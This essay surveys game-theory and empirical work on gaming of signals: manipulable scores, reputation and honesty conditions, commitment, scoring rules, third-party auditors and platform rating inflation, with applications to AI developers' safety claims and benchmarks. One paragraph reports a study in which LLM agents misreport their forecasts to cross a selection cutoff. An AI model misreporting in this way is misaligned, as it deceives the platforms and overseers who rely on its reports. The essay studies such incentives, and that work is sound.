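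### Learning how much to trust a score

The ceiling on influence also assumes that the audience has found the right weight to give the signal. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* describes how it might search for that weight. A naive audience studies scores from before anyone had a reason to game them and decides to trust them fully. Senders then game their scores, so the old weight no longer fits the data, and the audience estimates a new one. It may repeat this until the weight stops changing.

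In the calculation above, that search works only if the stakes are modest. With s = 10, an audience that starts with w = 1 provokes gaming with a spread of 10, sees that scores have become almost worthless, and cuts the weight to about 0.01. Gaming then nearly stops, the next batch of scores looks very reliable, and the audience raises the weight back to 0.99. It keeps swinging between trust and distrust, much as the populations in the faking game could. An audience that adjusted the weight only slightly each time would settle at 0.2.

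The swings matter because the ceiling fails in periods of high trust. With a weight of 0.99, the spread of gaming's influence is about 9.8, compared with 0.4 in equilibrium. The ceiling protects an audience only if the audience's trust matches the current amount of gaming.

Heavy gaming is a poor guide to how much a score is worth, because the two can rise together. Suppose the audience learns more about senders' motives, so that the standard deviation of its uncertainty about γ falls from 1 to 0.2. With s = 10, the right weight on the score rises from 0.2 to 0.5. A sender of any given ability then games two and a half times as much, because the audience gives the score more weight. *How Much Does The Market Know* (2019) describes the same effect in company accounts, where managers bias their reports more when investors understand their motives better, because share prices then react more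 to the reports.

### More readers, less information

Frankel and Kartik found in *Muddled Information* that publishing a score to a wider audience can harm those who already use it, because each new observer gives senders another reason to game it.

The linear calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose one group of readers uses a score and s is 2, so they learn half of the variance in quality. Then a second group starts to use the score, and senders care about its opinion as much as the first group's. The stakes double to 4 and w falls to 0.34, so the first group learns about a third of the variance. Researchers who compare methods on a benchmark might lose information in this way once investors begin to read it, even if the questions stay the same.

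### When a noisier signal works better

In the signal-jamming model, senders gamed a precise test more than a noisy one, but the precise test was still better for the audience. The same is true in the linear calculation, but not always when the audience has to make a yes-or-no decision.

Si and Zhou (2026), in *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling*, study an evaluator who approves or rejects applicants and would reject them all if there were no test. Applicants know their own quality, and better ones find each unit of effort to raise their scores less burdensome. The evaluator gains nothing from the effort itself. If the test is precise enough, there is an equilibrium in which all the good applicants and the best of the bad ones put in enough effort to clear the pass mark, while the rest make no effort.

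A more precise test then makes applicants who make no effort less likely to pass by luck, and those who do make an effort less likely to fail by bad luck. But effort also becomes a surer route to approval, so more bad applicants decide it is worthwhile. When the test is already very precise, there is little left to gain from reducing luck. The harm from the extra bad applicants then outweighs the improvement, and the evaluator would have done better with a slightly less precise test.

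Si and Zhou trace the problem to the pass mark. A little more effort greatly helps an applicant near the mark but barely helps one far from it, so a better test leads some applicants to go from no effort to a lot. They show that the problem never arises when the reward rises smoothly with the evaluator's belief. It also goes away if the evaluator can commit to a pass mark in advance.

In their model, members of a group whose ability the test measures less precisely win approval less often on average. An evaluator choosing where to look for applicants may still prefer that group, because fewer of its weak members will try to game the test.

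Noise can help cheap talk as well. Blume and colleagues work through an example in which b is a tenth of the scale and one message in 126 is replaced by a random one. Without errors, the best equilibrium has two intervals, with a cut at 30. With errors, there can be three, with cuts at 4 and 32. The random messages almost always look like the lowest message, so the audience reads that message as 10 instead of 2, which makes the weakest senders willing to admit how weak they are. The remaining variance falls only from 37% to 36%. But noise also permits some communication when b is between a quarter and half of the scale, where error-free messages would convey nothing.

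### When gaming ability is worth knowing

Whether a score that mixes quality with gaming ability does any harm depends on what the audience wants to know. Frankel and Kartik point out in their slides that if the audience wants to measure gaming ability, higher stakes make the score more useful rather than less. An employer, for example, might reasonably care how hard applicants will work to get a job.

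Many audiences will want to know about both quality and gaming ability, γ. Suppose that, in the linear model, the audience cares about the average of the two. With no stakes, the score reflects only quality, and the audience learns half of the variance in that average. When the stakes, s, are 2, the score equals quality plus γ, so it reveals the average exactly. At higher stakes, γ starts to dominate the score and the audience learns less, about 85% of the variance when s is 10.

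Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024), in *Stakes and Signals*, tested the effect of stakes with data from Brazil. The ENEM, a national exam for school leavers, was first used to measure the quality of high schools, so students had little reason to care about their own scores. From 2009, federal universities began to replace their own entrance exams with it, some at once and others five or more years later. Students in different states therefore took the same exam with very different stakes. Reyes and colleagues compared how results changed across states as the universities switched, among students who would probably have taken the exam anyway.

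Gaming seems to have increased, as the theory predicts. The gap in average scores between private and public schools widened by about 10%, and the largest gains went to private schools that built their teaching around exam preparation. But the scores became better predictors of whether students stayed in college and graduated, with correlations rising by roughly 10% to 30%. The correlations also rose among students on the same college courses, so the improvement doesn't only reflect better scores getting students into courses with higher graduation rates. The earnings data came too early in students' careers to be conclusive.

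The exam questions suggest why. Private-school students improved on a wide range of skills, and tended to improve most on those that best predicted success in college. Much of what looked like gaming may therefore have been learning, or a sign of the persistence that college requires. Reyes and colleagues also cite earlier research on tests used to judge schools, which found that gains on high-stakes tests did not always carry over to low-stakes ones.

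The Brazilian result is strong evidence that raising the stakes does not always make a signal worse. But it covers a single increase in stakes, starting from a test that mattered little to the people taking it. If universities want a mixture of ability and persistence, the linear model also predicts that the signal will improve over that range, then get worse if the stakes keep rising.

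## The view that reputation keeps senders honest

Most of the game-theory models so far cover a single signal, so a sender that games it has no future trust to lose. But an AI developer will release more models, and it wants customers to believe the next test score too. A sender's reputation is the audience's current belief, based on the sender's record, that the sender is honest or able. If that reputation is valuable enough, the sender may pass up a gain from gaming today to protect it.

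### When honesty pays

Suppose a developer can gain G today by exaggerating a safety result, and the audience catches the exaggeration with probability d. If caught, the developer is never believed again and loses V in every later period. A gain in the next period is worth δ times as much to the developer as the same gain today, where δ is between 0 and 1.

Losing V in every later period costs the developer

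δV + δ²V + δ³V + … = δV/(1 − δ).

It suffers this loss with probability d, so honesty pays when

G ≤ d × δV/(1 − δ).

If V = 1, δ = 0.9 and d = 0.5, the limit is 0.5 × 9 = 4.5, so the developer will stay honest unless it can gain more from one exaggeration than from 4.5 periods of trust. If a single exaggeration is not worthwhile, neither is a series of them, because the developer faces the same choice in every period in which the audience still trusts it.

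The table shows the largest gain the developer will pass up, with V = 1.

| Chance of detection, d | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 9 | 99 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 4.5 | 49.5 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9.9 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Patience can make up for weak detection, but it doesn't help if the audience never finds out. A developer with δ = 0.99 that is caught one time in ten has slightly more to lose than a developer with δ = 0.9 that is caught every time.

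In the faking game, gaming stopped growing only when the signal had become worthless to buyers. Reputation can keep a signal useful, because a sender that meets the honesty condition does not game at all, and the audience can take its signals at face value. However, V is large only if the audience expects honesty. If the audience expects lies and ignores the sender, the sender has no trust to lose and so no reason to be honest.

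Permanent distrust is also a severe punishment that the audience may not want to carry out. If it forgives the developer after five periods, the limit in the example falls from 4.5 to 1.8. In *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025) study an adviser and a decision-maker who deal with each other repeatedly and can renegotiate. Threats can in principle give the decision-maker the best possible outcome, but no outcome close to it survives renegotiation. The two typically compromise instead. For example, the adviser may tell the truth while the decision-maker agrees not to use it purely for its own benefit.

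### Enemies who behave like friends

The honesty condition assumes that there is always another period. If everyone knows which period is the last, a selfish sender will lie in it and the audience will not listen. The sender then has no trust to protect in the period before, so it will lie then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Kreps and Wilson (1982) showed in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* that a little uncertainty about a player's motives can prevent this. If some senders might be honest, a selfish one can gain by passing for one of them.

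Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, applied this idea to information. The audience does not know whether the sender is a friend or an enemy and can judge only by the sender's record. The friend always tells the truth. The enemy wants the audience to believe the opposite of the truth, but sometimes tells the truth to build up its reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it.

A two-period example with invented numbers shows how the enemy chooses. In each period, the sender knows the answer to a yes-or-no question. The audience starts out thinking yes and no are equally likely, and learns the answer afterwards. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the sender is a friend. An enemy gains a point for each percentage point it moves the audience's belief away from the truth, and loses a point for each percentage point it moves that belief towards the truth. The second period counts X times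 as much as the first, to represent a longer future.

An enemy will lie in the second period. If its reputation is still 80%, the lie cuts the audience's belief in the right answer from 50% to 20%, a gain of 30 points for the enemy. If enemies always tell the truth in the first period, the audience believes every first message completely. An enemy then loses 50 points by telling the truth, whereas lying would gain it 50 but destroy its reputation. Telling the truth is worthwhile if 30X is at least the 100-point difference, so the future must count at least 3⅓ times as much as the present.

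If X is only 2, the enemy lies about 53% of the time in the first period. A truthful sender's reputation then rises from 80% to 89%, because some enemies have exposed themselves by lying. When X is above 3⅓, enemies always tell the truth in the first period, so the audience can't tell them from friends. They then lie in the second period, which means reputation has only delayed the deception. An enemy has even more reason to wait if it expects an unusually profitable occasion later.

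### Hiding among honest mistakes

A single lie exposes the enemy in this example because friends are never wrong. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to senders whose information is unreliable, such as insiders and financial gurus. Investors who see a bad forecast cannot tell whether the forecaster lied or made a mistake, so an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out".

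Suppose an honest forecaster is right 80% of the time, and a manipulator with equally good information lies half the time, so it is right only 50% of the time. The audience is 80% sure that a forecaster is honest. By Bayes' rule, one wrong forecast lowers that belief to 62%, and two correct forecasts then bring it back to 80%. The manipulator's reputation falls on average, but no single error proves that it lied.

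Honest mistakes also weaken the honesty condition. If the audience punishes every apparent falsehood, and an honest report looks false with probability f, honesty pays when

G ≤ (d − f) × δV/(1 − δ(1 − f)).

Gaming now raises the chance of punishment only from f to d. A reputation is also worth less, because even an honest sender will eventually lose it by accident. With f = 0.1, the limit in the earlier example falls from 4.5 to 1.9. AI benchmarks have this problem, since a model that does worse in use than on a test may have been trained on the questions or may suit the test better than the job. Benabou and Laroque concluded that when honesty is hard to verify, it may be necessary to restrict trading by insiders, which reduces what they can gain by lying.

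Audiences may also hear about only part of a sender's record. Mell (2015), in *Fooling Some of the People Some of the Time*, assumes that each customer hears about one remembered act, chosen at random, and expects the sender to repeat it. If cheating is more tempting when customers are more trusting, a moderately patient sender improves a poor reputation and runs down a good one, so its reputation hovers around a level at which some customers trust it and others don't.

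A sender can behave worse when customers remember more of its past acts, because each act becomes a smaller part of its record. Suppose cheating earns the sender 4 from a trusting customer and 1 from a wary one, honest service earns 2 from a trusting customer and 0 from a wary one, and δ is 0.9. Mell's formulas then imply that a sender with no good acts on its record will start to build a reputation if customers remember 10 acts, but never will if they remember 20.

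Public relations has mixed effects in this model. When an expert steers customers towards a sender's good acts, a reputation becomes easier to build, so impatient senders behave better. But patient senders behave worse, because they need fewer good acts to keep customers' trust.

### Advisers who fear looking biased

Concern for reputation can also make honest senders less honest. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, gives the example of a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor way to address racism. If she tells a policy maker this, he will think she is more likely to be racist and will discount her advice on other questions. So she may recommend a policy she thinks is wrong to make sure he listens to her later.

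The same thing could happen to someone who reviews AI models for a government. Suppose half the reviewers are honest, and the other half secretly favor developers and always say "safe". Safe and unsafe models are equally common, and an honest reviewer judges a model correctly 75% of the time. After the government learns whether the model was safe, Morris's formulas give its belief that the reviewer is honest.

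| Reviewer's verdict | Model turns out safe | Model turns out unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe" | 43% | 20% |
| "Unsafe" | 100% | 100% |

The reviewer's reputation started at 50%, so an honest reviewer loses credibility by saying "safe", even when that verdict is right, and gains credibility by saying "unsafe", even when that verdict is wrong.

This temptation changes the advice only if it is strong. With these numbers, and with losses equal to the square of the government's error, honest reviewers can still always tell the truth unless the next decision matters more than about 12 times as much as this one. (This assumes that biased reviewers care equally about the two decisions.) Beyond that point, honest reviewers who think a model is safe will sometimes call it unsafe. If the next decision matters enough, the verdicts carry no information. Honest reviewers say "unsafe" so often that a verdict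 of "safe" looks very suspicious, so biased reviewers no longer have a reason to give it.

Morris notes that reputation destroys information in this way only when the current decision is relatively unimportant. That is reassuring if advisers want a good reputation only to influence later decisions. But they may also want promotion or public approval, and those motives could distort advice on important decisions too.

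Friends do not have this problem in Sobel's model, because the enemy wants the audience to be wrong and does not favor a particular answer. No answer is suspicious in itself, so telling the truth does not harm a friend's reputation. Morris's model better fits public disputes in which everyone knows which answer a biased expert would prefer. Even there, concern for reputation can keep advisers truthful if they know the answer for certain or can later prove what they knew.

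It is unclear whether the audience gains overall. Biased advisers may give better advice to protect their reputations, and the audience may learn who is biased, but it may also lose the honest advisers' information. Chen and Ishida (2015), in *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, found that the distortion can also go the other way, with unbiased experts in some circumstances deliberately taking a "politically incorrect" position for the sake of their reputations.

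### When a bad sender has a long future

According to the honesty condition, a sender that cares more about the future has more reason to be honest. But this assumes that the sender can keep the audience's trust by being honest. Ekmekci and colleagues study a startup that may not be able to. A viable startup produces good performance figures without manipulation, while an unviable one can match them only by boosting its figures at a cost, for example by using special promotions to inflate its number of users. The investor sees noisy figures and wants to drop the startup if it isn't viable. A startup that cares more about the future has more to gain from continued funding, so it has more reason to boost its figures.

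The amount of boosting depends on how suspicious the investor is. In one worked case, a bad startup does not boost its figures while the investor puts the chance that it is bad below about 20%. Boosting then increases until that estimate reaches 57%, the point at which the investor wants to withdraw. It decreases after that, and the startup gives up at 63%.

Expected performance can therefore rise just before the investor pulls out, even though confidence is falling. Ekmekci and colleagues show that this happens whenever there is any boosting and the investor has frequent enough chances to withdraw. They point to Theranos, Luckin Coffee and WeWork, which reported strong sales or expanded rapidly while suspicion of them was growing. These cases illustrate the prediction, but testing it would also require counting the companies that had similar spikes and survived.

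Better measurement may not help. If the figures contained very little noise, the investor would soon identify a bad startup that did not boost them, so a bad startup boosts them almost all the time. When the investor can withdraw quickly, it does no better than it would without the figures. The same happens when both sides are extremely patient. But if only the investor becomes more patient, it can wait for more evidence and does almost as well as if it knew whether the startup was good.

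The startup games its figures so heavily because the investor cannot promise to ignore bad ones. Ekmekci and colleagues suggest that deadlines, grace periods or very large fines for boosting might help.

### A reputation for keeping one's word

*A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) studies a firm that announces what it will do and then either does it or doesn't. Customers can see whether the firm kept its word in the past. The firm may be honest and always do what it announces, or it may be opportunistic and do so only when that benefits it.

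A calculation shows why an honest record should win customers over. Suppose customers start out 10% sure that the firm is honest, and call a period distrustful if they see at least a 20% chance that it will break its word. Whenever the firm keeps its word in such a period, its reputation rises by a factor of at least 1/0.8 = 1.25. Ten distrustful periods would raise its reputation from 10% to at least 93%, and an eleventh would take it past 100%, which is impossible. A firm that always keeps its word therefore faces at most ten distrustful periods, however long it stays in business.

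But customers may believe that only an opportunist would promise high quality. An honest firm will then promise low quality, so it never gets the chance to prove them wrong. Fudenberg and colleagues show that this problem disappears if customers are slightly unsure which actions the firm can take, for instance because an inspection may sometimes force it to deliver high quality. Even an honest firm that prefers to promise low quality must then sometimes promise high quality, so customers can no longer conclude that a firm making that promise is an opportunist.

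In one of their examples, a firm could average 0.8 per period if customers always believed its promises. Suppose that in 1% of periods it can deliver only high quality, and in another 1% only low quality. If it is patient enough, it will average at least 0.778 in every equilibrium. A firm that could not make announcements, and could only build a reputation for high quality, might average 0.6.

This result depends on a lasting public record that shows, at least statistically, whether the firm kept its word. Customers don't need to know what the firm promised, and the proof works only if each customer sees its promises from a limited number of past periods. The result also covers announcements about the quality of a finished product, as long as quality depends partly on luck. For AI developers, the equivalent would be a record of whether earlier claims about their models held up, so someone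 would have to check those claims after release.

The guarantee relies on some firms being honest by nature. *Trust and betrayals* (Pei, 2021) studies sellers who all gain by betraying a buyer's trust, although good service costs some of them more than others. Buyers see every past outcome. Suppose that buyers trust a seller only if the chance of good service is at least 50%, and that a trusted seller earns 1 from bad service. Good service costs some sellers 0.2 and others 0.6. A high-cost seller can average at most 0.4 per period if buyers know its cost, but it can average about 0.62 if they don't, because it can sometimes pass for a low-cost seller.

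Neither kind of seller is consistently honest in the equilibria that come close to these maximum payoffs. In the equilibrium Pei constructs, high-cost sellers build a reputation, exploit it and then rebuild it. So even perfect monitoring of past outcomes does not guarantee steady honesty. Pei (2020), in *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost*, found a related pattern among senders who differ in how much they dislike lying. In the equilibria that are best for the sender, every type has times when it is certain to tell the truth or certain to lie, rather than randomizing between the two.

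### Surviving to face the punishment

A sender can lose its future trust only if it is still around when the audience discovers the gaming. If a developer has an 80% chance of surviving each period, the effective value of δ falls from 0.9 to 0.72, and the limit in the original example falls from 4.5 to 1.3. A company that is close to failure, or that can start again under a new name, has almost nothing to lose by exaggerating. Slow detection also lowers the limit, to 1.6 at most if the punishment comes ten periods later than in the original example.

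Reputation is therefore most likely to restrain an established developer that has a good product and many years of sales ahead, and that makes claims outsiders can check soon after release. It does much less to restrain a struggling developer whose product cannot succeed honestly, or a forecaster whose predictions nobody can check for decades.

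## The view that the rules of measurement set the level of gaming

Where reputation is too weak to keep senders honest, an evaluator can reduce gaming by changing the rules. In most of the models discussed so far, the audience waits for a signal and then responds in the way that is best for it, and senders game as much as that response makes worthwhile. The audience or evaluator can instead commit, which means choosing its response in advance and binding itself to it. In this view, the amount of gaming depends on the rules an evaluator sets for using scores, checking claims, and appointing and paying the people who report to it.

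### Committing to trust less

In the faking game, buyers trusted a quarter of all passes, just enough for a fake to break even, and the test was worth nothing to them. Suppose buyers instead commit to trusting slightly less than a quarter of passes. A fake still costs 1 but now brings in slightly less than 1 on average, so no unsafe developer fakes. Buyers trust about 7.5 of the 30 remaining passes, all from safe models, and gain almost 15. If the cost of faking doubles, they can trust almost half of the passes and gain nearly 30, whereas without commitment the higher cost did not help them.

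The promise is hard to keep because once nobody fakes, every pass is genuine, and a buyer who sees one would rather trust it. If developers expect buyers to break the promise, they will start faking again.

Frankel and Kartik found the same temptation in the linear model, where senders differ in gaming ability. With stakes s and a weight w on the score, the evaluator's average squared error in the earlier example is

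error = (1 − w)² + s²w⁴.

The first term comes from giving real quality too little credit, and the second from gaming. An evaluator without commitment takes the gaming as given and ends up with a weight w that satisfies w + s²w³ = 1. A committed evaluator also allows for the extra gaming that a higher weight would cause, and chooses w so that w + 2s²w³ = 1.

| Stakes, s | Weight without commitment | Weight with commitment | Weight that would then fit the scores best | Error without commitment | Error with commitment |
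|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

An evaluator that sets the weight slightly below the one that best fits the scores loses almost no accuracy, because error barely changes near that weight. The fall in gaming more than makes up for this loss. But the evaluator would be tempted to break its promise once the scores are in. As the fourth column shows, when s is 1, an evaluator that promised a weight of 0.59 could then cut its error from 0.29 to 0.26 by switching to 0.74.

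These gains in accuracy are modest, although senders also spend about a quarter less on gaming when s is 1. Commitment can matter much more if weaker senders are better at gaming. Suppose gaming ability is almost exactly the opposite of quality and s is just over ¼. If the evaluator commits to a weight of 2, gaming halves the differences between senders' scores, and the weight doubles them again, so the evaluator judges almost everyone correctly. Without commitment, the narrower gaps lead the evaluator to raise the weight, which makes weak senders game more and narrows the gaps further. It ends up with a weight near 4, where weak and strong senders get nearly the same score and the evaluator learns almost nothing.

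Underweighting is the wrong policy if the evaluator cares enough about gaming ability itself. In the example with s = 1, the evaluator should give the scores more weight than they justify if gaming ability makes up over 38% of what it wants to measure.

Competition also makes commitment difficult. Frankel and Kartik point out that a bank that relied too little on credit scores would lose out to its rivals, as would a college that relied too little on admissions tests. A dominant search engine can commit more easily because websites adjust to its rules. A single buyer of AI models has no such power over developers who tune their models to a popular leaderboard.

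An evaluator who reacts less to a score may set either a higher or a lower pass mark. *Testing under Information Manipulation* (Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun, 2021) studies evaluators who commit to a pass mark that discourages weak candidates from improving their results and encourages strong ones to do so. If the effect on weak candidates matters more, the pass mark should be unusually harsh when most candidates are probably weak and unusually lenient when most are probably strong. If the effect on strong candidates matters more, the reverse holds.

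### Publishing a score instead of the data

An evaluator that can't commit to ignoring information can arrange not to see it. In *Scoring Strategic Agents*, Ian Ball adds an intermediary, such as a credit-scoring company, that sees several measures of a sender and publishes a single score. The intermediary gives too little weight to the measures that senders game most unevenly and too much to others. Readers would like to correct the weights, but they can't recover the separate measures from the score.

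For example, suppose the intermediary has two measures of quality. The first is noisy, but nobody can game it. Quality and the noise each have a variance of 1. The second is the gameable score from the linear model, with s = 2. A calculation using Ball's conditions gives the following weights and errors.

| | Weight on the noisy measure | Weight on the gameable measure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
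| Readers see both measures | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.291 |
| Readers see only the best combined score | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.276 |
| Readers commit to their own weights | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.271 |

Hiding the separate measures achieves about three quarters of the improvement that full commitment would, without requiring readers to keep a promise, though they must trust the intermediary. The method also needs at least two measures, because readers could work out a single measure from a linear score.

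There is some evidence that rules like these work in practice. Ball cites a field experiment in which Björkegren and colleagues estimated how people would manipulate their data and designed a decision rule to allow for it. Their rule outperformed one that ignored manipulation.

### Catching some of the lies

In the cheap-talk example, customers could believe only vague claims. Balbuzanov's *Lies and consequences* gives the audience a probability p of detecting a false message. Even a small p can make exact claims credible, although detection tells the audience only that the sender lied, not what the truth is.

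In the same example, a developer wants the customer's estimate to be 5 points too high on the scale from 0 to 100, and its loss is the square of the gap between the estimate it wants and the one it gets. An honest developer therefore loses 5² = 25. A developer at 45 that claims 50 loses nothing if the customer doesn't notice the lie. If the customer notices and lowers the estimate to 0, the developer ends up 50 points below what it wants. A 1% chance of this adds an expected loss of 0.01 × 50² = 25, which cancels the gain from lying. A detection rate slightly above 1% can therefore keep every developer honest.

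The table shows the range of detection rates that Balbuzanov's conditions imply, for developers who must make exact claims.

| Conflict of interest | Detection rates that can support full honesty |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1% to 99.7% |
| 10 | 4% to 98% |
| 20 | 20% to 87% |
| 25 | 50% only |

A detection rate of exactly 100% also works, but rates just below it do not. The developer most tempted to make a given false claim loses p(1 − p) times the square of the gap between that claim and the customer's estimate after noticing the lie. This loss approaches zero as the detection rate p approaches 0 or 1, because the developer is deterred by not knowing which estimate it will get.

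When detection is almost certain, a developer can tell a lie that it wants the customer to notice. The customer cannot prevent this by answering every exposed lie with an estimate of 0, because a developer at 0 would get that estimate for honesty too and could claim 8 without risk. Exposed claims below 10 must therefore lead to a high estimate, such as 100. But a developer at 95 wants an estimate of 100, so it can claim 8 and count on being caught. Balbuzanov shows that this problem disappears if senders can make vague claims, such as "at least 40". Full honesty is then possible whenever the detection rate is high enough.

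The low detection rates in the table depend on the customer responding severely to exposed lies. If the customer instead assumed that an exposed developer was average and set the estimate at 50, a false claim of 50 would carry no penalty. The model also assumes that honest claims never look false. False alarms would weaken the incentive to be honest, as they do with reputation.

### Paying advisers for accuracy

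An evaluator can also pay for accurate reports, but this works less well if the people reporting care about the decision. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (Wüthrich, York and Parkes) shows this with the example of a city that asks climate scientists how much to spend on flood barriers, when some of them may have ties to construction companies.

Suppose the city spends $100,000 for each percentage point of storm risk, and one scientist privately gains 0.1% of whatever it spends. The city pays her up to $50,000 using the Brier score, which deducts an amount proportional to the square of the forecast's error. If she had no stake in the spending, she would earn the most on average by reporting her true belief. But exaggerating by one percentage point costs her only $5 in expected pay and earns her $100 from the extra spending. Her best choice is to add 10 points, which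 costs her $500 and earns her $1,000. If she believes the risk is 20%, she will report 30% for a net gain of $500, and the city will spend $3 million instead of $2 million.

Let C be her share of the spending, ℓ the amount the city would spend if a storm were certain, and M the maximum payment. The extra spending is then

Cℓ²/(2M).

Doubling the payment halves the distortion but never removes it. The gain from exaggerating is proportional to the exaggeration, and the penalty is proportional to its square, so a small enough exaggeration always gains more than it loses.

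Wüthrich and colleagues prove that no finite budget can eliminate this kind of manipulation in every case. Whatever rules the city uses for payments and decisions, there are some beliefs and interests for which the distortion is at least roughly the advisers' total outside interest divided by the payment budget, multiplied by how sensitive the decision is to their reports. When the city averages the reports of n advisers, this bound is proportional to ℓ²/n. Ten advisers with the same combined budget and outside interest would therefore reduce the $1 million distortion to about $100,000. Making the decision less sensitive to the reports also helps, but then the city responds less to real danger.

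Bribery is easier to prevent, because the briber has to find it worthwhile. Suppose a builder offers the scientist a share of all the city's spending. It then has to pay her a share of the $2 million the city would have spent anyway, as well as of any increase. With the payment rule above, a builder that keeps 1% of the spending as profit will not offer a bribe if M is at least $250,000. If it keeps 10%, M must be at least $2.5 million, which is more than the barriers would cost. A bribe that depended only on the extra spending would be harder to prevent.

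Accuracy payments also work less well when selection depends on a cutoff. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines a platform that selects the AI agents with the highest reports. In test cases where an agent just missed the cutoff and could cross it by misreporting, misreporting was always the agent's best choice if the platform didn't reward accuracy. Rewarding accuracy with a Brier score reduced this to 28% of cases. A payment rule that used audits and offset the benefit of selection eliminated it, but the platform has to calculate that benefit correctly.

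Forecasters may also try to influence the event they are predicting, for instance by making it easier to predict. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes paying each forecaster for doing better than the others. If one forecaster makes the outcome easier for everyone to predict, the others' scores also rise, which cancels the gain. The payments then give forecasters no reason to influence the event, though a forecaster may still have an outside interest in what happens.

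### Who hires the auditor

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a change to the audit rules in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

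The researchers randomly assigned about half of the experiment's 473 plants to a new system, in which they chose the auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000. The researchers also had engineers check some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors.

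Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The pattern was clearest for soot and dust from boilers. Auditors put 73% of those readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the engineers found only 19% in that range. Auditors reported 7% of plants above the limit, while the engineers found 59%.

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement in reporting did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

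These figures imply that, if auditors never reported a clean reading as dirty, a report of compliance was correct about 66% of the time under the old system and about 92% under the new one.

The old system also shows that a legal requirement can keep gaming worthwhile after a signal has lost its credibility. The regulator thought the audits were too inaccurate to use for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review, yet plants kept buying false reports. They had to submit an audit or risk closure, and an unfavorable one could still lead to a penalty. The same could happen under laws that require audits of AI developers.

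Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, random checks would do little if plants could still hire the most lenient auditor, and higher pay without checks would leave auditors free to take bribes. The reform almost doubled the cost of each audit and relied on engineers whom the plants could not choose.

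### Institutions that give way to pressure

Changing who appoints the checker moves the problem to the new appointer. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022) give the example of a national leader who publicly commissions a report on the economy from the central bank to persuade a foreign firm to invest. With a known probability, the bank is independent and follows the announced method. Otherwise, the leader secretly decides what it reports.

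The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm can make a large investment, a small one or none, and a large one is worthwhile only if the firm is at least 75% sure that the economy is good. The leader wants as much investment as possible, counting a large investment as 2 and a small one as 1.

| Chance that the bank is independent | Average investment | Firm's average profit |
|---|---|---|
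| 100% | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Two thirds | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Less than two thirds | 1 | 0.25 |

The firm does best when the bank sometimes yields to the leader. If the bank is fully independent, the leader commissions a deliberately vague report, which is "good" 75% of the time in a good economy and 25% of the time in a bad one. This report persuades the firm to invest more, but the firm's profit is the same as it would be with no report.

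If the bank is independent only two thirds of the time, that report would no longer persuade the firm to make a large investment. The leader therefore has to commission a fully truthful one. Out of 100 cases, the firm then hears "good" in all 50 good economies and in about 17 bad ones, where the bank gave in to the leader. "Good" is correct 75% of the time, which is just enough to persuade the firm to make the large investment. Lipnowski and colleagues call this productive mistrust.

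The benefit disappears abruptly if the bank's independence falls even slightly below two thirds. No report can then make the firm 75% sure, so the leader might as well provide no information. The audience gains from mistrust only if it knows how weak the institution is and the leader can respond by commissioning a more informative report.

In an earlier version of the paper, Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2019) also let the leader choose how independent to make the institution. When addressing a varied public, the leader makes the institution fully independent if the news is bad and fully compliant otherwise. The public has more reason to believe good news if it knows that the institution will report bad news honestly.

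### Platforms that inflate their ratings

An organization that publishes ratings may earn money from the trades those ratings encourage. *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin, 2025) models an online marketplace that takes a commission c on each sale. Good sellers deliver and bad sellers don't. A good sale is worth r to the buyer and r to the seller before commission, while a bad one costs the buyer 1 and gives the seller 1. The marketplace labels good sellers "good" with probability α and bad sellers "good" with probability β. Sellers gradually copy whichever type earns more.

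Mislabeling bad sellers brings in extra commission, but only up to a limit. Good sellers stay in the market only if their advantage in getting the label outweighs the higher profit from cheating, which requires

β < α(r − c)/(1 − c).

Beyond this limit, buyers stop trusting the platform and its revenue falls to zero. With r = 0.85, c = 0.72 and α = 0.9, the platform can label up to about 42% of bad sellers "good".

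Buyers can lose a lot before that happens. With these numbers, raising β from 0 to 0.4 increases the platform's revenue by only about 0.5% but cuts buyers' gains by 12%. The threat of losing their trust therefore stops the platform from destroying the market but does not make it protect buyers.

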